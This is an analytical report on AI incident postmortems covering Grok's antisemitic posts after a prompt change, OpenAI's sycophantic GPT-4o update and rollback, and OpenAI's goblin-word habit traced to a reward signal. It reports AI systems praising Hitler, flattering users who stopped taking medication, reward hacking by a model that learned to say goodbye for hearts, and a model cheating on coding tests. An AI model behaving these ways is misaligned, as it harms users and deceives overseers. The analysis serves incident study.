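xAI said the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". PC Gamer reported that Musk called it "a system prompt regression". In software, a regression is a change that breaks something that used to work, so the term implies that Grok had worked properly before the update.

The company's main evidence came from ablations of the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three instructions that xAI identified as responsible:

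- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI said that these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances so that its replies would be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech. It put particular blame on the instruction to follow the user's tone.

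The company also said that no other service using a Grok model was affected. Mowshowitz found no reports of trouble in the private version of Grok. This supports xAI's diagnosis, but the private version also differed in other ways, such as not answering strangers in public threads, where users could build on each other's provocations.

The stray set also contained two sentences that Newsday had found in the public prompt in May, which instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority. xAI did not list them among the instructions it blamed, and Grok had not praised Hitler while using them in May. They may still have been harmful. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust that month, and that xAI had not clarified whether the unauthorized edit was responsible.

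xAI's ablations are better evidence than the end of the posts on X, because several things changed there at once. The company removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, and on July 9 it released Grok 4. But it published no figures from the ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how often Grok misbehaved with each line, or whether any one of them was enough alone.

The bigger problem is that an ablation changes the prompt and keeps the model the same, so it can show that the prompt mattered but can't rule out that the model contributed too.

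| | Without the three lines | With the three lines |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | No similar outbreak reported in the private version | Praise of Hitler and other offensive posts |
| Another company's model | Ordinary replies | No published result |

xAI's claim is reasonable if it means only that nobody altered the weights on the night of July 7. If it means that the weights played no part in the behavior, it needs the missing result in the table. The three lines were the trigger, and whether they would have had the same effect on another model is a question about Grok's disposition.

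### Where the antisemitism came from

The three lines are instructions about how to speak. If Grok had only mirrored its users, all of the content would have come from their posts. Some of it did, as when neo-Nazis got Grok to join in a game of spelling out a slur one letter at a time.

The Steinberg exchange doesn't fit so well. The troll's post was hateful toward white people and, as quoted in the video, did not mention Jews. Grok added the remark about the surname. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. That is hard to verify from screenshots because users can hide instructions to Grok in their messages, as Mowshowitz warned.

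Grok could also have picked up the content by searching X. CBS News reported that users thought it was drawing on far-right troll accounts for its claims about Steinberg. The video suggests a feedback loop in which Grok found posts about its own outbursts and took them as a guide to its character. Days later, something like this did happen to Grok 4. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI said the model had searched the internet when asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

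The remaining source is the weights. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that some personalities appear so often in training data that a model can easily adopt them. The far-right troll is presumably one of them, and later training determines how readily a model imitates it. At xAI, that training had a political slant. According to a Business Insider investigation cited by CBS News, xAI told its human "AI tutors" in onboarding documents to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The experts consulted by The American Prospect thought Musk was almost certainly using fine-tuning, prompt changes or both to push Grok to the right. This evidence makes the weights a plausible contributor, though it doesn't show that xAI trained Grok to be antisemitic.

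Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* objects that training data would not explain why Grok changed so much after a single update. This is a good argument against training as the only cause, but it is weaker against the possibility that a disposition was already in the weights and needed a trigger.

Some of the offensive replies also seem to predate the stray instructions. Mowshowitz describes earlier replies in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominated Hollywood and that critics blamed them for subversive content. VentureBeat noted that only a month before, Grok had linked claims of "Jewish control" to antisemitic myths. If these replies did come before 11 PM on July 7, the three lines cannot explain them, but the weekend's edits to the public prompt or a new model might. According to the 80,000 Hours video, there was decent evidence that xAI had quietly introduced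 a reasoning model that weekend, and that this model produced the posts. If so, xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the underlying model would be much weaker, since the old model might not have reacted to the lines in the same way.

### The missing comparison with other models

Mowshowitz was very confident that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would not have behaved like this with the public "politically incorrect" line, the suspected cause, in their prompts. This was an opinion based on experience with the models, and it didn't cover the other lines because xAI had not yet disclosed them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing the three lines on other companies' models.

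The experiment would be cheap to run. A researcher could reconstruct the threads from screenshots, add xAI's instructions, and collect several hundred replies from each model with and without the three lines. If Grok gave an offensive reply 1% of the time, about 300 replies from another model with none offensive would be good evidence that its rate was lower. If every model praised Hitler, the lines would be dangerous in almost any model, and Grok's training would matter less. If only Grok did, xAI would need to look for a fault in its weights. If no model reproduced the posts, including Grok, the researcher might have left out something important, such as the search results.

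The New York Times ran the opposite experiment, testing Grok as xAI changed its instructions. The Decoder reports that by July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of questions, especially those about government and the economy, but still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The effect of the instructions therefore depended on the topic, as one would expect if training had left stronger tendencies on some topics than others.

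### Fixing the trigger and the hidden fault

Reliability engineers often deal with a change that exposes an older fault. Suppose they raise the number of users a program can serve at once from 100 to 1,000, and the program begins to mix up customers' records. The new limit is the trigger, and the hidden fault is a bug in how the program keeps users apart. Restoring the old limit ends the incident within minutes. The engineers then fix the bug, because a later change could expose it again. Finally, they raise the limit to 1,000 in a test system and check that the records stay separate.

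xAI's published account covers the first of these steps. The equivalent of fixing the bug would be to train Grok to match a user's tone without adopting the user's hatred. The final check would be to put the three lines back and rerun the threads. xAI did rerun simulated threads, but it was testing the repaired system, presumably without the lines.

The instruction to match people's tone is a fair explanation of Grok's swearing, but a poor one of its praise for Hitler. The stray set of instructions also included one to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality", and by xAI's own account Grok put being engaging ahead of its core values. That is a value-related failure, and so a second fault in addition to the prompt change. xAI could stop giving the instruction to match tone, but this is an ordinary request, and other companies that build products on Grok may well make it.

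### Training changes and later incidents

xAI did raise the possibility of changing the training. On July 8 it said that X's users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved". A few hours after @grok returned, Musk said that several hours of work on the system prompt had failed to avoid both MechaHitler and answers he considered too left-wing, as the 80,000 Hours video recounts. But xAI does not appear to have published any account of retraining Grok to remove the tendency. Grok 4 can hardly have been the remedy, because it came out the day after the incident.

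xAI continued to rely on prompts. It edited Grok 4's instructions to correct the surname the model gave itself and to stop it from looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The Decoder noted that Grok 4's prompt also permitted well-supported "politically incorrect" statements, although xAI had just removed such permissions from Grok 3.

In March 2026, X users started asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, and it responded with racist abuse. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes a Sky News analysis that found profane attacks on Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 of them. An X executive told British MPs that the company's engineers were investigating, according to a report carried by Vibe 107.6.

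These posts seem to show the same readiness to go along with users that Musk had described in July 2025, when he called Grok "too compliant". But xAI had released new models since then, so the tendency may have carried over or arisen again. This time the reported trigger was a plain request from users, which xAI could not remove by deleting a line from its own prompt.

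## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025: a model rolled back

About two weeks before Grok's replies on South Africa, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people too much. xAI could fix its May incident by restoring an old prompt, but OpenAI had changed the weights, so it had to replace the model with an earlier one.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of what is true or good for them. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that ChatGPT reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees,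 reported that ChatGPT told a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea that it had potential. OpenAI was more worried that the model fueled anger, validated doubts and urged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

### The timeline and the repair time

OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives dates and describes the training. Willison (2025), who had found the first thin, compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

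OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. In its release notes, the company described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Fortune reported that on Tuesday afternoon CEO Sam Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paid users would have the older version later that day.

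How long did the repair take? OpenAI gave few clock times, so the answers below are in days.

| Start of the clock | Prompt edit, late April 27 | Rollback complete, April 29 | Release of GPT-5, August 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 27: OpenAI recognizes the problem | Hours | 2 days | 102 days |
| April 25: the update reaches all users | 2 days | 4 days | 104 days |
| April 24: the update reaches its first users | 3 days | 5 days | 105 days |
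| March 27: release of the version that OpenAI later restored | No repair | No repair | 133 days |

The team's response time is measured from April 27, but users' exposure has to be measured from April 24. The prompt edit is a doubtful end point for that exposure. OpenAI said the edit mitigated much of the harm but published no measurement, and months later it wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts influence a model less than further training does. Five days is therefore a fair figure for users' exposure to the April update.

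The last column and the last row make sense only if the older version was also sycophantic. In that case, restoring it on April 29 did not fix what had been wrong since March, and the problem lasted until OpenAI released a model trained to flatter less.

### What the rollback restored

Employees called the April update HH and the late-March version restored in the rollback GG. Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries take these to include GG. They also report that in March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe.

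OpenAI could have removed the flattery by restoring a checkpoint older than GG, but it chose GG to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding.

OpenAI has not published a sycophancy score for HH, so nobody outside the company can say how much the rollback helped. It did publish scores for GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real ones, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, nearly three times the 0.052 of GPT-5's standard model (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. The GPT-4o in this comparison was the version in use in August, which may have differed from GG, but it was the model OpenAI had kept after the incident.

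An outside test, Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, gave a similar impression. It measures how strongly models reinforce a user's delusions. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 scored best, while GPT-4o was more of a "glazer" (slang for a flatterer) and told the simulated user, "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o, which surprised an OpenAI researcher.

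*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested was sycophantic, giving people more considerations for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. The rollback therefore ended ChatGPT's extreme flattery but still left it at a high level.

The difference may have mattered a great deal to some people. The Times counted almost 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, including nine who went to the hospital and three who died. The article does not sort the cases by model version, and the conversations may not have caused the crises. Still, the reporters describe ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer, a period mostly after the rollback.

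The release of GPT-5 did not end GPT-4o's use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many people missed the old model's personality, and that Altman soon promised to bring the model back for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### How several good changes could make a bad model

According to OpenAI, its engineers build an update by testing many small changes to the training separately, then combining the promising ones in a single model. The candidates for the April update included new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

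One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This is plausible when reward signals are summed. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.10 more reward than a flattering one. A new signal based on ratings, after multiplication by its coefficient, gives the flattering answer 0.08 more, and another new signal gives it 0.04 more. If an engineer adds either new signal alone, the honest answer still gets the higher total reward. With both, the flattering answer's total is 0.02 higher, and RL makes that answer more likely. This doesn't require any complicated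 interaction between the new signals, only that their combined effect exceeds the primary signal's margin.

Testing each change alone cannot catch this problem, and testing every combination soon takes too many training runs. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, each needing its own run. Testing only the final combined model takes far fewer runs, but it catches the problem only if one of the tests measures it.

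OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The company does not appear to have published a final assessment. According to the Times, whose account is more definite, teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This may well be right, but neither account mentions the obvious experiment of retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery goes away.

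The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. On April 29, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. The launch prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, much like the instruction xAI blamed in July. In the postmortem, OpenAI describes the prompt edit as a mitigation but does not list the launch prompt as a cause. If engineers had tested HH with each prompt, they could have said how much of the flattery came from the launch prompt.

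It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected ratings for years but apparently never trained on them in this way. But in its first account, the company said it normally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models. Perhaps only the form or weight of the signal was new. If earlier models had learned from the same ratings without becoming so sycophantic, the ratings alone can't explain the update's sycophancy.

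### Meta's experiments with user reactions

The best public evidence on the ratings comes from Meta, which ran a controlled version of the missing experiment on its own models. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to a new reward signal, which predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Meta then gave each version to a random group of users, who sent it at least a million prompts.

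| Coefficient of the heart signal | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. At the highest setting, it sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Hearts are rare, at about 1,000 per million answers. The strongest version earned roughly 280 more, while producing about 20,800 more answers with a "bye".

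The helpfulness column supports OpenAI's explanation. The helpfulness score fell as the new signal gained weight, even though Meta did not lower the helpfulness coefficient. Meta scored the objectives on separate sets of prompts, so the setup was not quite the simple sum described above, but a new signal still weakened the effect of an old one. Han and colleagues also found that the model predicting hearts was bad at telling factual answers from false ones.

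However, they did not measure sycophancy. They found a more cheerful tone and more exclamation marks, which are very different from encouraging someone to stop taking medication. A heart also expresses affection more clearly than a thumbs-up, so it may push a model further toward warmth.

Another Meta team examined thumbs-up ratings and decided not to use them as a reward in RL. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a small study, the team found that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer later. A reward based on these ratings therefore discourages clarifying questions. Users also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and the team wrote that this reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy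 problem. That claim seems too strong, because their examples are phrases like "have a good night" and they published no sycophancy scores.

The twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model won more than 70% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but engagement fell when real users tried it. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to exploit the reward model. Meta's test with users exposed the fault, whereas OpenAI's was one of its reasons for launching the update.

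### The decision to launch

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of skills such as math, coding and chat, and safety evaluations focused mostly on misuse by malicious users. Expert testers then talked with the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". A small share of users also tried it in an A/B test, in which random groups get different versions.

HH did well on the automated evaluations. It also did best in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. But in the vibe check, members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. It did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

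The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. If it did reach the people who approved the launch, they had a more specific warning than "slightly off."

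OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI's research on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, had not become part of the release process. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI chose favorable numbers over unfavorable impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test deserved less trust than it got, because it measured the model partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used as a reward. The test served as a canary release, but it compared HH with the old version on a measure that sycophancy improved.

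Meta's researchers had noticed the same danger with their heart predictor. Across ten models, its scores on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. The researchers recommended using the predictor to screen releases, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mostly captured a positive tone.

Still, OpenAI's decision is easier to criticize in hindsight than it was to avoid at the time. Testers who dislike a change in tone may just be used to the old one. OpenAI has not said how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their objection should have had.

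### Was the root cause the reward, the missing test or the decision?

The new reward signal likely contributed to the model's flattery. OpenAI's own review supports this, and Meta's experiments support it in part. But the rollback removed the signal along with everything else in the update, and nobody has published a result from putting it back. GG also flattered people, apparently without the additional signal, so the signal can explain only why the flattery got worse in April.

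A sycophancy test might have stopped the release, although the lack of one did not make the model sycophantic. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what such a test would have shown. Even a poor score might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI used its existing evaluations for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

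The third candidate for the root cause is the way OpenAI made the decision. In effect, an expert's objection could not stop a launch when the metrics were good. Under a different rule, the company would have held HH back without needing a new evaluation or a better theory of the reward. The rule also exposed users to every other bad behavior that nobody had thought to measure. If a root cause is whatever most threatens future releases, this is the best candidate of the three, even though it had no effect on what the model learned. The other repairs are still necessary, because a company that blocks bad models but keeps training them will seldom release anything.

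### OpenAI's promised changes

OpenAI's main promise was to formally approve a model's behavior before each launch. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good.

| Promise in spring 2025 | What OpenAI has made public since |
|---|---|
| Let behavior problems block a launch | No threshold, and apparently no case of a launch blocked over personality |
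| Evaluate sycophancy before release | Scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for some updates | Apparently no account of one for a ChatGPT personality update |
| Announce updates with their known limitations | Limitations for some products in June 2025, but not for several later updates |
| Let users choose among personalities | Several options by October 2025 |

The first row is hard to judge from outside, because a company has little reason to announce a model it decided not to release. The nearest public case is a rollback in June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, this time because its automated monitoring tools had detected more content flags. But users had already received the model, and content flags measure something other than sycophancy.

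OpenAI has kept its promise to evaluate sycophancy better than its other promises. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, it also introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance. The GPT-5 sycophancy scores warrant some caution because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, and training on a measure tends to improve it even when the underlying behavior improves less. The reduction in sycophancy with real users is more reassuring, although OpenAI did not say whether it used a different grader to measure it.

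A blocking test for sycophancy should pass a model only if it resists baseless objections and accepts sound ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models which defer less to users also tend to revise their answers less when given good reasons. A company that blocks launches on a sycophancy score alone could therefore select for stubborn models.

OpenAI has done worst at keeping its promise about release notes. It listed known limitations for a voice update and for o3-pro in June 2025, but its entries for the 2026 updates to GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant describe improvements and list no limitations. Some of these updates corrected habits that the launch checks had missed. In March 2026, 13 days after announcing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI reduced the model's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

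The commercial pressure behind the April decision has continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in the memo linked to the announcement was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had outperformed its rivals on measures that included daily return visits.

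## OpenAI's goblin habit, 2025 to 2026: a behavior traced to one reward signal

OpenAI never published proof of which change made its GPT-4o update sycophantic, but a year later it traced a smaller problem to one reward signal. Its models had begun comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. This is the clearest published case of a company finding the source of a behavior in training. It is also an easy case, because the habit was a quirk of style rather than a value-related failure. A "little goblin" in an answer harms nobody, so the habit barely counts as a behavioral incident.

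### From complaints to a reward signal

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the habit to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI gave no absolute rates and did not find the increases alarming at the time.

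Some months later, employees and users noticed a bigger increase in GPT-5.4. This time engineers split the traffic by personality, a setting that adds instructions to ChatGPT's system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Dividing mentions by responses for Nerdy and for everything else gives the ratio between the two rates:

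(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

Goblin mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere. OpenAI argued that a habit picked up from a general internet trend would have been spread more evenly. But a model that had learned about goblins from the internet would still mention them more when told to be playful, and people who choose a nerdy personality probably also ask more questions about fantasy games. The ratio narrowed the engineers' search to Nerdy, but the goblins could still have come from the users, the prompt or the training.

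With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, engineers then compared outputs from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Holding the task constant ruled out the users' choice of topic as an explanation. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that engineers audited.

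OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21), and in an audit of that size, chance would produce a share at least that high only about 1% of the time. However, engineers were looking at several signals, and the most suspicious of them would look somewhat bad by luck.

It is also unclear what the signal rewarded. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, so the signal may have rewarded the playfulness and not the mention of goblins. Engineers could check by changing "goblin" to "bug" in a few thousand answers and scoring them again, but OpenAI reports no such test.

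For the training itself this makes no difference. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait spreads in RL whenever it tends to occur in the outputs that training makes likelier, even if the reward ignores it. They derive the same formula that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. For a trait that can be read off the output, it is

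change in the average level of the trait = Cov(w, s)

where s is how much of the trait an output has, and w is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose 10% of outputs mention a goblin, and a training step makes each of these 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.10 × 1.2 − 0.10 = 0.02, so the share rises to 12%. The equation is a form of bookkeeping. It accounts for a change between two checkpoints but can't forecast the next one, and it doesn't say why the goblin outputs became likelier.

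A style feature's link with reward also only imperfectly predicts whether the feature will become more common. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines a model trained to argue about moral dilemmas. Of the style features significantly linked to reward, 82% moved in the direction of higher reward, but bullet points became more common even though they were linked to slightly lower reward. Engineers who relied on reward scores alone to explain the bullet points would have ruled out the right training run or blamed the wrong signal.

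OpenAI's engineers therefore tracked creature words over the course of training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to everything else. Something common to both conditions, such as a second reward signal, could also have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy signal would distinguish the two explanations.

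### How a reward for one personality changed the others

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But the same weights produce answers with and without that prompt, so an update that makes goblin mentions more likely with the prompt can easily make them more likely without it. The model may learn "mention goblins when told to be nerdy" or just "mention goblins", and both earn the same reward during Nerdy training.

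Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied which of these a model learns. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that mentioned goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts. One model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under the others.

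They also used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit mostly stayed limited to that sentence. The goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than under other prompts. Across 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviors and 15 prompts, a habit tended to spread less to other prompts when the training prompt had shifted the model's internal activity further from its default state. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

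On this evidence, the goblin habit should have stayed within OpenAI's Nerdy personality. A further experiment suggests why it may have spread beyond it. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the goblin training with a distinctive system prompt.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the distinctive prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
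| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the distinctive prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the distinctive one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training without a prompt produced 46.4% on its own, which is most of the 68.0%. The later training added about 22 points under prompts it had never used, although the same training produced only 0.4% in a fresh model. Once a habit is part of a model's default behavior, reinforcing it under one prompt seems to reinforce it under others too.

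ChatGPT may have been in a similar state. OpenAI says the goblins may have started before GPT-5.1. If they were already appearing in ordinary answers, Nerdy training would have spread them further than it could have in a model without the habit. This is a conjecture from much smaller models, which learned from examples rather than from a reward. The spread was even wider in the one RL experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran. A model that learned to cheat on coding problems under one prompt cheated about 50% of the time under that prompt, and 54% of the time under a prompt that told it not to.

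### Model outputs as training data

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as training examples. According to OpenAI, RL rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins. Such answers become more frequent, so more of them end up among the fine-tuning examples. A model trained on these examples mentions goblins more often, and its outputs can become examples in turn.

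Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the whole example, including words unrelated to why the example was chosen. When engineers searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

If an answer written under the Nerdy prompt enters the data without that prompt, the next model learns to write that way for everyone. OpenAI did not say whether this happened, or how much of the spread came through the data. The search shows only that the data contained examples that could feed such a loop. Engineers could test whether the loop mattered by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one with the goblin examples and one without, which would take far less compute than repeating the RL.

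Reliability engineers have a similar problem when a faulty program writes bad records into a database. Rolling back the program prevents new bad records, but somebody still has to clean up the existing ones. Likewise, removing the Nerdy reward doesn't remove the goblin references already in the training data, and a new model can learn the habit from them without receiving the reward.

### Why the repair was slow

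OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which it could do without changing the model's weights. If Nerdy users had then received answers like everyone else's, goblin mentions would have fallen by about two thirds, and the company's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The remaining third would have continued because the model still had the habit.

For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. This was too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before engineers found the cause. Employees who tested the new model in Codex immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had.

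By then OpenAI could either retrain the model or mask the habit, and it chose to mask it with an instruction in Codex's prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends to all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Users found it within days of GPT-5.5's release in April because OpenAI publishes Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared there twice. OpenAI published an explanation on April 29, along with a command for running Codex without the instruction.

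Masking a habit this way takes little effort and is good enough for goblins, but it would be less reassuring for a dangerous habit. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept every harmful request, then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. The model still accepted 26.2% of harmful requests, while the original model accepted none.

OpenAI might have avoided some of this by investigating properly in November. The personality labels presumably existed then, and splitting the traffic by personality would have taken little effort. But engineers had little reason to investigate a rare word that had become somewhat more common. They could have found plenty of other words whose use rose as much after a model launch, most of them for ordinary reasons.

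A better safeguard would keep a habit from spreading. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers when no system prompt is present. When they trained a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant," the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% of answers to 4.5%, without lowering the rate under the training prompt. In the coding experiment, it reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt tested and preserved most of the gain in accuracy. A company could train a personality this way without knowing which tics the model might pick up. However, the penalty preserves whatever the model did before, so it wouldn't remove goblins that were already in the default answers.

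How well OpenAI's repair worked is unknown. The company's chart ends with GPT-5.5, and it does not appear to have published creature-word counts for later models, including the GPT-5.6 family, whose *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out in July.

### The Nerdy reward on the three tests

Retiring the personality removed the Nerdy prompt but left everything the reward had taught the model. The resulting drop in goblin mentions confirms that the prompt brought them out, as the traffic figures had already shown. A removal test for the reward requires a later model trained without it. Even if OpenAI published a low count for such a model, readers couldn't tell which change had worked, because the company removed the reward and filtered the training data together.

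Nobody has published a restoration test, which would repeat the training with and without the Nerdy signal. Zhao and colleagues made goblins appear at will, but they used examples that contained goblins. Their result shows that the habit can spread but doesn't establish that this reward started it.

The Nerdy reward is most useful for explaining why some conditions were affected more than others. It explains why the goblins were concentrated in one personality and why they became more common during training. Comparing models is harder because OpenAI has not said which ones it trained with the reward. If the goblins appeared before OpenAI began using the reward, then it amplified a habit that came from somewhere else.

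If other companies' models had also started mentioning goblins more often, shared internet text would be a more likely cause than a reward that only OpenAI used. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, could make that comparison. It published a chart of creature words by model, with no instruction suppressing them, in a message quoted in the LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, but the chart covers only GPT models.

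All of OpenAI's published evidence is therefore correlational, but it is varied enough that it is hard to think of another cause that fits all of it. A second signal that also rewarded goblins could explain the rise in both conditions, but the audit should have found it. The Nerdy reward very likely amplified the habit, and OpenAI's wording, that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training, is about right.

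### What made the goblins traceable

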